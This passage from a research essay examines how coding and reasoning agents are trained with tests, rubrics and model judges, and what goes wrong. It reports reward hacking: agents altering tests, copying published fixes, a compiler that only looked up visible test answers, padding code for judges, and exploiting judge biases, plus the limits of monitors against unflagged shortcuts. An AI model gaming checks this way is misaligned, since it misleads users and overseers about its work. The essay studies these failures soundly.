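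The team then sorted tasks by how often one of its models solved them. Faulty tasks were much more common among those the model never solved than among those it usually solved. A developer who saw only the pass rates might have mistaken the faulty tasks for the hardest ones and spent more computing power on them.

Filtering the training tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The filtered and unfiltered tasks required the same kind of work and differed only in how well their tests matched their descriptions.

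OpenAI's audits relied partly on human engineers, which makes it less likely that the reported faults are explained entirely by an AI judge mistaking difficult tasks for faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers a benchmark that people had already screened for bad tests. It examined the 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct work.

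A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and five experienced engineers reviewed each one. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, and others checked so little that incomplete work could pass. Some descriptions left out requirements or pointed the agent toward the wrong behavior.

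The best pass rate on these tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of them are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound one. Lenient tests explain some of those passes. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered a detail it had no fair way of knowing.

In training, tests so strict that every attempt fails only waste computing power, but with lenient tests the agent learns to do incomplete work. Faulty tasks also weaken one argument for the rival view, that an agent could still learn from error messages when all its attempts fail. If the tests require a misspelled message, the agent will learn from the error messages to misspell it. Some failures that seem to require a better way of learning could be fixed with better tests instead.

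### Rewarding a shortcut

A test suite checks only the code an agent submits, so an agent can pass by finding and copying the original programmers' published fix instead of repairing the code itself. The Qwen Team had already removed later changes from the repositories' histories and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it, but the agents still found shortcuts.

Most of the suspicious behavior the team catalogued did not seem to help agents pass. Across the training tasks, about 60% of attempts passed. Attempts in which the agent altered the tests or the way they ran passed less often, perhaps because agents resort to this when they are already stuck. Attempts in which the agent retrieved a finished solution, however, passed 72% of the time. They made up only 4.3% of attempts, but reinforcement learning can make a rare behavior common if it succeeds.

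The GRPO arithmetic shows how. Suppose honest attempts pass half the time, shortcuts pass 90% of the time, and the agent takes a shortcut in one attempt out of ten. The mean reward is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54. The average advantage of each kind of attempt is:

- shortcut: 0.90 − 0.54 = +0.36
- honest work: 0.50 − 0.54 = −0.04

So training encourages the shortcut and, on average, slightly discourages honest work. Suppose the agent later takes the shortcut in 60% of attempts. The pass rate rises to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%, while honest passes fall from 45% of all attempts to 20%. Someone watching only the pass rate would think training was going well.

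*The Verification Horizon* reports the same pattern in a real training run. The pass rate stayed high while a growing share of the passes came from shortcuts, and the rate of passes without shortcuts dropped sharply late in training.

To prevent this, the team added a monitor that examined the full record of each attempt, including the commands the agent ran, the sites it visited and the files it changed. When the record matched a known kind of shortcut, the training program reduced the reward. In the example above, cutting the reward for shortcuts to zero would lower the mean reward to 0.45, giving honest work an average advantage of +0.05 and shortcuts −0.45. At regular intervals, an AI reviewer looked through recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team added those that recurred to the monitor.

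The team then compared models trained with and without the monitor. A "clean" pass is one that the monitor did not flag:

| Benchmark | Clean passes, no monitor | Clean passes, monitor | Flagged passes, no monitor | Flagged passes, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% | 64.98% | 41.35% | 0.70% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% | 66.33% | 23.76% | 0.84% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% | 50.27% | 20.61% | 0.13% |
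| Average | 40.22% | 60.53% | 28.57% | 0.56% |

A score based on the tests alone counts both clean and flagged passes. On that measure, the unmonitored model scores higher, averaging 68.8% against 61.1%. A laboratory choosing by test score alone would therefore have released the model that cheated in more than a third of its attempts.

### What the monitor measured

The same monitor shaped the training and classified passes as clean, so the results partly show that the model learned to avoid what the monitor penalized. If the model also learned a shortcut that the monitor didn't recognize, passes that used it would count as clean. The regular updates make this less likely but can't rule it out. A monitor also can't observe whether a model is recalling a fix from memory, which requires no suspicious commands. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce original fixes from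 SWE-bench Verified.

It is also unclear how much better the monitored model became at repairing software. A shortcut counts against the unmonitored model's clean score even on a task the model could have solved honestly. The monitor flagged 37.76% of that model's attempts. Clean passes made up 40.22% of all its attempts, or about 65% of the unflagged ones. The same calculation gives about 61% for the monitored model.

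That comparison may overstate the unmonitored model's skill, because the model may have taken shortcuts on the hardest tasks and solved only the easier ones without them. But the comparison doesn't rule out that the two models were about equally skilled and the monitored one just took fewer shortcuts. A better test would put both models in an environment where no shortcut is available. The Qwen Team did cut off internet access in a different test, where agents built whole programs from a description.

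An agent's willingness to do the repair itself still matters to users, because nobody has published a fix for a company's newest bug and an agent that has learned to look for one will waste its time. In terms of the two-laboratory thought experiment, the team improved the verifier without changing the repair tasks and got 20 points more honest work. This is good evidence that faulty verification holds coding agents back, but weaker evidence about how much skill they lose because of it.

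People who think the problem is discarded feedback could cite the monitor's success as partial support, because the monitor read the record of each attempt, which ordinary RLVR reduces to a single verdict. However, the team used that record only to correct the reward, not to teach the agent what it should have done.

### Visible tests and hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI measured a similar problem in coding agents that they didn't train. In *SpecBench* (2026), they asked agents to write 30 programs from scratch. The smallest was a reader for a common data format, about 1,500 lines long in the researchers' own version, and the largest was an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each agent received a full description of the program and a set of visible tests, and could keep revising its program until it passed them. The researchers then ran hidden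 tests.

The visible tests check features one at a time. The hidden tests combine features that the description already requires, as real users would. For a database, for example, one visible test might check joining two tables and another might check grouping rows, while a hidden test would check both in one query. The researchers' own programs pass both sets, so a large gap between an agent's two scores means the visible tests made its program look better than it was.

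The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden scores, depending on how the researchers organized its revisions. More capable models had smaller gaps, though none eliminated the gap entirely. Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation in gaps, so it doesn't reliably predict the gap for any single program.

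In the worst case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced a program that only looked up stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the lookup program because its visible score was higher. No training took place, so choosing the highest-scoring program from many versions can be enough to select an exploit.

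Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results "reward hacking", but deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately and failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent may have stopped because it had passed the visible tests, or it may not have known how to design the program properly, and we can't tell which from the gap alone.

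In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, including some about as hard as the hidden ones. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for one database, but it grew by 25 points for the compiler and hardly changed for several other programs, which suggests that poor tests were not the whole problem. The researchers conclude that richer tests help an agent that has the necessary skill but lacks the signal, and may not help when the work is too hard.

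That is a limitation of the verifier view, at least for agents already in use. In training, better tests might still teach an agent the skill it lacks, but only if some attempts passed, or if some came closer than others and the reward reflected the difference.

Even a large test suite can miss an entire kind of requirement. Zhao and colleagues also examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written with human supervision. It passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs, but only 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests. Nearly all its failures came from accepting programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The standard suite didn't test for this because it contained only valid programs.

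### Would a maintainer accept the work?

In real software projects, maintainers decide whether to accept a patch, or proposed code change. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares their judgment with the results of the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches from five AI models. They weren't told whether a patch came from a person or an AI.

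Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%. The models scored about 35 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests before this adjustment, and about 24 points lower after it. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

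Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others failed to fix the reported problem or broke other parts of the program. This second group counts as false positives even by the narrowest standard, because the code didn't work. The tests weren't meant to measure style, but poor style still makes a patch less useful.

The gap also changes how capable an agent appears. METR estimated the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant approval by maintainers. These estimates are rough because the benchmark contains few very short or very long tasks.

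METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. METR also didn't test whether training on automatic checks had caused these problems, and a model that had never trained on tests might write messy code too.

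Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, was also the newest model in the comparison. SWE-CoWork, a benchmark from November 2026, tests more recent models in a simulated company where requirements are scattered among 26 colleagues and sometimes conflict. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since an agent can pass most of an assignment's tests without finishing it. But they suggest that the newest agents have trouble when they aren't given a complete description of the task.

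Coding, the usual example of a verifiable field, is only partly verifiable. The fast progress of coding agents is evidence of what training can achieve with partial verification, and their remaining faults are often in parts of the work that tests don't check.

Some benchmark designers now try to cover those parts. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark that measures whether agents' code is good enough to merge. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark grades each submission against a weighted list of criteria, and failing any essential one reduces the score to zero. A submission also scores zero if the agent consulted a source that contained the solution. Kimi K2.6, the best open model at the time of release, scored 16% on the benchmark's main set of tasks. Grading to this higher standard takes more work, because someone must write the criteria for each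 task and decide whether the code meets them.

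## Whether rubrics and model judges can replace an objective check

FrontierCode's weighted list of criteria is a rubric. Developers also use rubrics in training, with an AI model as the judge. If this works, agents can practice on research reports, medical advice and web design, and the shortage of verifiers becomes much less serious. But the agents may learn to get higher scores from the judge without doing better work.

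### From a rubric to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the basic method:

1. For each task, a person or a strong model writes 7 to 20 criteria and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The agent attempts the task several times.
3. A model judge decides whether each attempt meets each criterion.
4. The training program adds up the weights of the criteria that an attempt meets and divides by the total weight.
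5. GRPO updates the agent from these scores, as it would from any other reward.

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. Suppose a city asks an agent for a research memo on whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and the agent writes three versions:

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
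| Compares costs over the life of the buses | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Gives a source for every cost | 1.0 | yes | no | no |
| Discusses how cold weather affects range | 0.7 | no | yes | no |
| Suggests a date for the decision | 0.3 | no | yes | no |
| Avoids presenting a manufacturer's estimates as test results | 0.9 | yes | no | no |
| Score | 3.9 in total | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

Memo A, for example, scores (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.9)/3.9 = 0.74. The mean score is 0.50, so the three memos' advantages are about +0.24, +0.01 and −0.25. A verifier that passed only perfect memos would have failed all three, so every advantage would have been zero and the agent would have learned nothing from them.

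In another version of the method, the judge reads the rubric and rates the whole answer from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up fixed weights, which Gunjal and colleagues call brittle.

### What rubrics add to a judge's opinion

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. One experiment used 3,500 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, and tested the model on 1,000 others:

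| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Adding either a rubric or a reference answer to the judge's rating improved results by about eight points, and adding both improved them by 12. Models wrote rubrics about as useful as people's, but only when the models had a good answer to work from. Rubrics therefore reduce the need for automatic checks more than they reduce the need for experts.

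GPT-4o-mini both assigned the rewards and graded the trained models, so some of the gain may come from the models learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, avoids this problem because its scores don't depend on a model judge. On that test, the best rubric method beat using the judge's rating alone by a small margin, up to 7% in relative terms.

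### How models exploit rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, where the method of Gunjal and colleagues originated, found that GPT-4o-mini is easy to exploit as a judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 training steps, they had three leading models check the criteria that the judge had newly credited. In medicine, all three models rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, all three rejected 15% to 21% throughout.

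The mistakes fell into a few common types. A judge grading the bus memo might treat all the costs as sourced when only some were, infer a comparison that isn't in the memo, or count any mention of winter as a discussion of range. The stronger judge made the same types of mistakes, but about a seventh as many.

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. The three leading models compared a model's answers from before and after medical training with the stronger judge. They chose the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but the original model's on 78% when they didn't. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

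Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens because rubrics mostly reward adding things. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics went to containing something, and less than 9% went to being correct or leaving something out. A rubric writer can easily list what a good memo should mention, but not everything that could be wrong with it. A paragraph on cold weather earns its 0.7 even if the range it gives is false. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and the overall preferences came from models, which may dislike long answers more than patients do.

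The damage tends to appear late in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on science rubrics and had a stronger judge grade it every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising. They then left out a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no single trick would always raise the score. With about half the criteria missing, the stronger judge's score averaged 57.4% over the last 200 steps, compared with 50.4% for ordinary training. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a higher score than either average.

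A developer can judge when to stop training by having the stronger judge grade occasional samples, though it costs 20 times as much as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a sign that requires no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This probability stopped rising at about the same time as the quality of the answers.

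Models can learn to exploit a judge's biases, but they don't always do so. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 steps. It learned sooner when the rewarded habit already tended to appear in good answers. Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8% to 47.4%, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1%.

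These results suggest that rubric rewards are useful for a limited amount of training with a strong judge. They don't show that training longer on the same rubrics would keep improving an agent. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts, which should help with missing criteria but can't cover every way a model will find to exploit a rubric.

### Scoring code without running it

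Developers can also train a judge for one kind of work. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to read the full record of an attempted software repair and estimate the probability that it succeeded, without running the code. The training labels came from test suites, so the judge extends existing checks to new attempts but still needs them for training.

The coding model Qwen3-Coder-Max solved 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 74.6% when the judge chose the best of 32 attempts. In reinforcement learning, a smaller agent reached 51.8% with rewards from tests alone and 54.8% with the judge's score added. The judge can distinguish better attempts from worse ones even when all of them fail the tests, so the agent can learn from groups of attempts that would otherwise give it no signal. On four other benchmarks, training on the judge's score alone worked about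 as well as training on tests alone. But all of these benchmarks are also scored by tests, so the results don't show that the judge detects faults that tests miss.

Shum and colleagues also found that a judge can be good at choosing among attempts but bad at training an agent. Two early versions of the judge improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other. Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, whereas training uses every score. The version that failed in training often gave failed attempts high scores, and its estimated probabilities were about three times further from the true success rates than the other version's.

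### A judge that uses the web page

Web design is harder to test automatically, because a page can run without errors and still look terrible. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team first tried a judge that assessed a page's code and screenshots against a checklist of about 26 items per task. Its ranking of eight AI models was close to people's (correlations of 0.81 to 0.91), but it matched people's verdicts in only 34–41% of individual comparisons between pages. GRPO compares individual attempts at the same task, so the match rate is a better guide to how the judge would perform in training.

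In training, judges that only inspected the code or screenshots were vulnerable to padding. The agent learned to write longer and longer code, and its scores rose. *The Verification Horizon* describes an alternative that operates the page as a visitor would:

1. A model reads the task and the page's structure and plans a list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form.
2. A program performs the actions in a real browser and records what happens.
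3. A model judge grades the recording and the code against the checklist.

With this judge, the agent's test scores rose higher than with the other judges, and its code stayed about the same length. Extra code adds little reward if a button doesn't work. The judge still can't assess whether an animation feels smooth or a page looks polished, which the Qwen Team considers an open problem.

### Judging a whole repository

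The Qwen Team also built a judge for programs that an agent writes from scratch. The judge turns the description into a checklist, inspects the code and gives an overall score. The team tested it on 104 tasks with up to four programs each, and counted how often it picked the program that passed the most tests from the original project.

In the first revised prompt, the team told the judge to run tests instead of only reading the code, and the judge chose correctly 57.9% of the time. In later prompts, they told it to try the whole program, to stop repairing the code it was grading, and to read only the parts it needed. Accuracy reached 67.4% by the fourth version, then fell to 59.6% after the team added long lists of forbidden commands and further procedures.

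The Qwen Team concludes that too many rules overwhelm a judge. That is plausible, but one judge model's accuracy varied by about ten points between runs, so chance could explain much of the drop. The better choices also did little to reduce the average loss in test score, which was about nine points with both the first prompt and the fourth. When the judge picked the wrong program, it sometimes picked a much worse one.

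The team also used the judge to select training examples. The same model wrote the example programs and judged them. A smaller agent's score rose from 11.4 to 21.6 after training on about 9,100 randomly chosen examples, and to 23.5 after training on the same number of examples approved by the judge. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on any examples, and the judge's selection added about two points. Training on all 19,050 examples without the judge produced a slightly higher score, 24.8, but took more computing power.

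### Models that check their own proofs

A proof in ordinary language has no answer key to check it against, and a model can reach the right final number through bad reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to judge proofs. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound with minor errors, or 0 if seriously flawed, and the judge learned to predict those scores.

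The judge could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof a low score and inventing a flaw to justify it. The team trained a second judge to check whether the flaws were real. On a separate set of proofs, the second judge's average quality score for the first judge's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

Shao and colleagues next trained a model to write proofs, using the judge's score as the reward. At first this model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the judge easily found mistakes. They therefore made it grade its own work, with 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for an honest and accurate self-assessment. The model then received a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and the highest for fixing it.

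As the proofs improved, the judge had to improve as well. The team had the judge read each new proof many times, and the second judge checked its objections. If no reading produced a valid objection, the proof was automatically labeled correct. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced all human ones. This method is a working example of the Qwen Team's idea that a verifier must improve along with the agent, and it needed human experts mainly at the start.

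Lean is a more objective source of labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label every step of 10,634 proofs and trained judges that read ordinary language directly. It suggests doing the same in other fields where an exact check, such as a simulator in science, covers part of the work. The study didn't train a judge on the same proofs with labels from another model instead of Lean, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from Lean.

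### When judging is easier than doing

Judging is easier than doing when one flaw is enough to reject the work. A reader can refute a ten-page proof by finding a false step, without knowing how to prove the theorem. Judging is also easier when the judge has something the agent lacked, such as a reference answer or a finished page to click on. A judge has less of an advantage with the bus memo, because checking its cost estimates would require repeating much of the research.

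A judge no better than the agent can still help by reading the same work many times. Suppose the readings are independent and each has a 30% chance of catching a particular flaw in a proof. The chance that 16 readings all miss the flaw is then 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3%. But more readings also produce more false alarms. If each reading has a 5% chance of objecting to a sound proof, the chance that the proof passes all 16 is only 0.95¹⁶, or 44%.

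*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA that relies on repeated judging. Three versions of its Nemotron model write 384 proofs of a problem, and two of them each judge every proof eight times. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 verdicts give it full marks. Otherwise, the models revise the best proofs using the judges' criticisms, for up to eight rounds.

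The researchers tested several rules on 300 proofs, with a jury of three models from other companies supplying the correct verdicts:

| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First judge alone, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Second judge alone, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both judges, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both judges, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
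| Both judges, at least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The strictest rule suits this system because accepting a wrong proof ends the search, while rejecting a correct one only delays it. For training, the loosest rule would give the better reward if the errors were random, because its Youden's index (the share of correct proofs accepted minus the share of wrong proofs accepted) is about 0.44, compared with about 0.18 for the strictest.

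Repeated grading does not catch a flaw that the judge never notices. The system accepted one proof whose answer was refuted by a counterexample, yet the three Nemotron models had given it full marks in all 24 of their readings. An agent trained on such grades would learn to repeat the mistake. The danger is greatest where the judge has little skill, as on TASTE, a test of research judgment on which recent models have scored near chance.

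*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that a model trained only to judge its own answers also became better at solving problems. But the training checked those judgments against an objective verifier. Without it, nothing in the training would have corrected the model's wrong judgments.

### Gains that people have confirmed

The best evidence from human grading in favor of model judges comes from mathematics. Official graders gave NVIDIA's system 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one above the gold-medal cutoff, although it had no formal proof checker or other tools. On Problem 2, its model judges accepted none of the first 384 proofs, and a revised proof from the second round earned full marks. This suggests that the judges' criticisms helped, though another round of fresh attempts might also have succeeded.

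The system's own judges and the outside jury both scored its six proofs too high, at about 32 points. They gave too much credit on Problems 3 and 6, which the graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues observe that the models seem to miss the same errors. The error rates in the table treat the jury's verdicts as correct, so they may be too low.

Human experts also graded DeepSeekMath-V2. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition whose best human score was 90. These problems had been public for months before DeepSeek published its results, so the 2026 olympiad was a cleaner test. Stronger general models now do better than either system. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 solved every problem on the 2026 olympiad, based on AI audits that three former medalists reviewed.

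Human evaluations of web design also provide some evidence. The Qwen Team had an agent produce four versions of each page, kept the one that the page-operating judge rated highest, and trained a model on the results. The model's score on an internal test with human evaluators rose from 78 to 84. Because this compares the model with itself before the extra training, rather than with a model trained on randomly chosen pages, it doesn't show how much the judge's selection contributed. In the repository experiment, random examples produced most of the gain, and the same may be true here.

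The evidence that rubrics improve medical and scientific answers comes mainly from other models' judgments, and Mahmoud and colleagues show that those judgments can change when the models judge without the rubric. For code, the evidence comes from tests, although METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass. Model judges have eased the shortage of verifiers for proofs, and probably for web pages. A convincing test of whether rubric training improves research memos would have experts compare memos from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

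## Whether error messages and corrections teach more than a pass or fail

A developer can also keep the same verifier and make more use of the other feedback from an attempt. A program that crashes produces an error message, an airline's site gives a reason for rejecting a form, and a reviewer may write down what went wrong. Ordinary RLVR does not train on any of this text. If training on it made agents much more capable while the verifier stayed the same, that would be good evidence that agents are limited by how they learn rather than by how well anyone can check their work.

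### The information in a verdict

A verdict is most informative when it is hard to predict. If an agent passes a task with probability p, the verdict carries, on average, this many bits of information:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A pass or fail result carries at most one bit of information on average, which happens when half of all attempts pass. When 5% pass, it carries about 0.29 bits, and when one in a thousand passes, about 0.01.

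In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord compares this with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict every token of existing text. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, and Ord estimates that a model well into pretraining still gets about three bits from each token. He guesses that one attempt at an agent task that takes a person an hour and a half may use a million tokens. By these figures, training on such tasks offers roughly a millionth as much information per token as pretraining.

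Ord notes that these figures are upper limits. A model may learn much less from either kind of training, and much of what it could learn from internet text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, has very little value.

The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning often improves a model noticeably within ten updates, which is hard to explain by counting bits. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts provides feedback on every token, yet it usually works less well than reinforcement learning. The post argues that this is because a verdict concerns only success at the task, while imitation also trains the model to predict the many tokens that have little to do with success, which adds noise. A few relevant bits are enough if the model can almost do the task already, but far too few to teach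 it a language from scratch.

Learning little from each attempt may be useful if, as Patel argues, it helps a model keep the rest of its knowledge. He expects self-distillation to have the same benefit while giving the model feedback on every token.

Counting bits can also overstate how much an agent learns from an error message. A 200-token crash report could contain hundreds of bits, but most of them might encode file names and line numbers. Only experiments can show how much the text helps the agent learn.

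### Scoring the same tokens twice

Hübotter and colleagues call their method self-distillation policy optimization, or SDPO. It relies on the fact that a model can often recognize a mistake in its own answer after reading an error message. Training works as follows:

1. The model attempts a task several times, as in GRPO.
2. The environment runs each attempt and returns text, such as an error message or a list of failed tests.
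3. The training program shows the model the task again with that text added, along with a successful attempt from the same group if there is one. The model doesn't write a new answer. The program only computes how probable the model now finds each token of its old answer.
4. The program compares the two probabilities to get an advantage for each token.
5. The program adjusts the model so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

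The advantage in step 4 is the logarithm of a ratio:

advantage = ln(probability with the feedback in view / probability without it)

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to write a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. It writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the model gave the plus sign a probability of 0.6 when it wrote the answer, and gives it 0.06 given the feedback. The advantage of the plus sign is ln(0.06/0.6) = ln 0.1, or about −2.3. If the probability of "range" stays at 0.95, its advantage is ln 1 = 0, so training doesn't adjust it. GRPO would give every token of a failed attempt the same negative advantage.

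SDPO also computes advantages for about 100 likely alternatives at each position. If the probability of a closing bracket in place of the plus sign rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the bracket's advantage is ln 3, or about +1.1. The model therefore learns what to write as well as what to avoid. It can do so even if all eight attempts in a group fail, whereas under GRPO it would learn nothing from that group. SDPO adds little computing time because scoring existing text is much faster than writing new text.

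The method can be unstable, because the model that scores the old answers is also the model in training. When Hübotter and colleagues let the scoring model change as fast as the one that writes the answers, accuracy on programming problems never rose above about 36%, and training eventually broke down. When they scored with a copy that changed more slowly, accuracy reached about 50%.

### Gains on code and science

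In the main experiment, Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems. GRPO raised its accuracy from 27.9% to 41.2%, and SDPO raised it to 48.8%. SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final accuracy. Training used the same problems as the final evaluation and a random half of its tests, so the gains may not extend to new problems.

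SDPO uses the text and also gives each token its own advantage, and either change could explain the gain. To separate them, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each attempt, so every token in an attempt got the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, so both changes helped.

Error messages alone helped little. After 60 training steps, a model that learned only from the environment's messages scored 39.9%, slightly below GRPO's final score. A model that learned only from successful attempts in its own group scored 42.6%, and one that learned from both scored 48.3%. Most of the benefit of error messages therefore depended on having a successful example, and identifying one requires a verifier.

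The researchers also tried SDPO on science questions and a tool-use task that were graded only pass or fail. SDPO used the successful attempts in a group as feedback on the failed ones. It averaged 70.2% on new questions, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Neither method had any extra feedback, so GRPO must have left some of the information in the model's own attempts unused. The gain varied by subject. In chemistry, Olmo3-7B reached 80% with SDPO and about 57% with GRPO, but in biology GRPO did better with both models tested.

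Detailed feedback should matter most on tasks that a model almost never solves, because a pass or fail then carries almost no information. Hübotter and colleagues chose nine programming problems on which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of succeeding even once in 64 attempts, and trained it on one problem at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53% of the time, compared with 42% for repeated attempts alone and 36% for a long conversation in which the model could read its past feedback. After reading the feedback once, the model almost never wrote a correct program, but its next attempt often improved enough for training to continue. Nine problems is a small sample, and the researchers left out problems that none of the three methods solved.

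A model also has to be capable enough to use its feedback. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size and was slight for the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. An older model with 1.5 billion parameters learned less from SDPO than from GRPO. This suggests that SDPO will work better on stronger models, though the largest model tested had only about 8 billion parameters.

### Critiques in words

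Most tasks don't produce error messages, but a person or another model can write a critique of almost anything. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with critiques from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The small model answers, reads the critique and writes a revision. Training then makes the model more likely to give successful revisions as its first answers, without seeing a critique.

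Critiques sometimes help so much that every revision succeeds. GRPO's usual rule would then give every revision an advantage of zero, so Song and colleagues compare each revision's score with the average score of the first answers. If two of eight first answers pass and all eight revisions pass, each revision gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

They also tried a second method, which trains the model to predict what the critique will say. Both methods beat GRPO on first answers:

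| Task | GRPO | Learning from revisions | Learning to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| WritingBench (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

The model that learned from revisions did worse when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a one-sentence verdict of correct or incorrect. Showing the model critiques during ordinary GRPO training did little to improve its first answers on most tasks, because the model learned to use a critique but not to answer better without one.

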